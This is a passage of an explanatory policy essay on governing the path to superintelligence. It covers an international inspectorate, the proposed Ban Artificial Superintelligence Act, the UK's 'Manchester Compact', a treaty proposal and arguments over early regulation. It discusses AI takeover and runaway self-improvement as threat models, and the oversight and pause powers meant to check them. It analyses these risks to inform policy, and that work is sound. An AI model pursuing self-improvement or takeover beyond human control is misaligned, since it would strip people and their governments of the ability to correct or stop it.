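Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. In principle, this avoids a choice between caution and distributed power, because a shared slowdown lets many developers be careful at once. But an inspectorate strong enough to stop any AI project would, like any central enforcer, be worth capturing. Giving several governments a veto over its decisions would make it harder to capture, but also slower to respond when a project breaks the rules.

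If a government centralised AI, that could greatly change who was in a position to seize control, but nobody can yet say whether the overall risk would rise or fall. Divided power has often restrained rulers, but history is little help in measuring these effects because no past technology could improve itself or replace an army.

### Laws and treaties

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the bill would criminalize existing AI. A ban on precursors has to define them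 in advance, and a broad definition can cover systems that people already use safely. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Amodei opposes a general pause and wants a law based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. The government could also block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of assessing such risks is immature. He still prefers it to letting companies judge their own work.

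Britain wants an international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Rivals can accept such general principles more easily than a ban, but a government could sign up to "human oversight" and still give all the oversight to its president. The compact would protect people against malevolent rulers only if it also covered who does the overseeing.

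Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed safely, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The AI Futures Project's plan also begins with international coordination, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better in practice. Those rules could take effect sooner but would leave the race with China unchanged.

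None of these proposals is in force, so nobody can show what they would achieve. They could have a large influence, because a treaty that both the United States and China obeyed could provide years of extra time rather than weeks. The chance that any one person's support makes the difference is small and hard to estimate.

### Whether to make rules early

In late September, a group of AI researchers and policy leaders warned that there may be little time to act once AI can automate its own development. The group included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Olson. They estimated that AI with expert-level research ability could give one developer the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes weeks.

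They also said this was far from certain, because scarce compute, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Their proposals allow for that uncertainty. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and to pause or slow it if necessary. They also call for compulsory incident reports and independent evaluators.

Critics think early rules would do more harm than good. In Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, some argue that people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems, so a pause leaves them less safe. They also call regulating what nobody has built yet "backwards thinking". Critics of the employees' July statement said that its signatories were naive about China and that established companies might use regulation to keep out competitors, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The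 AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). One of the signatories also warned that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse.

The argument for learning from experience is strongest for dangers that people can face on a small scale first, such as cyberattacks. Companies can study an attack, fix the weakness and be better prepared for the next one. The argument is much weaker for a takeover, because people may not get a second chance. The worry about regulatory capture is also reasonable, and applies most to licences that only the largest companies could afford.

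These objections are stronger against some rules than others. A ban on advanced AI would do a lot of harm if no explosion were coming, since it could delay new medicines for years. Requiring a handful of companies to report incidents and admit inspectors would burden them little, wouldn't give China the lead, and would let governments find out whether stricter rules were necessary. A legal power to pause falls between the two. It does little harm until someone uses it, but a leader who wanted to seize control could use it to shut down every AI project except one.
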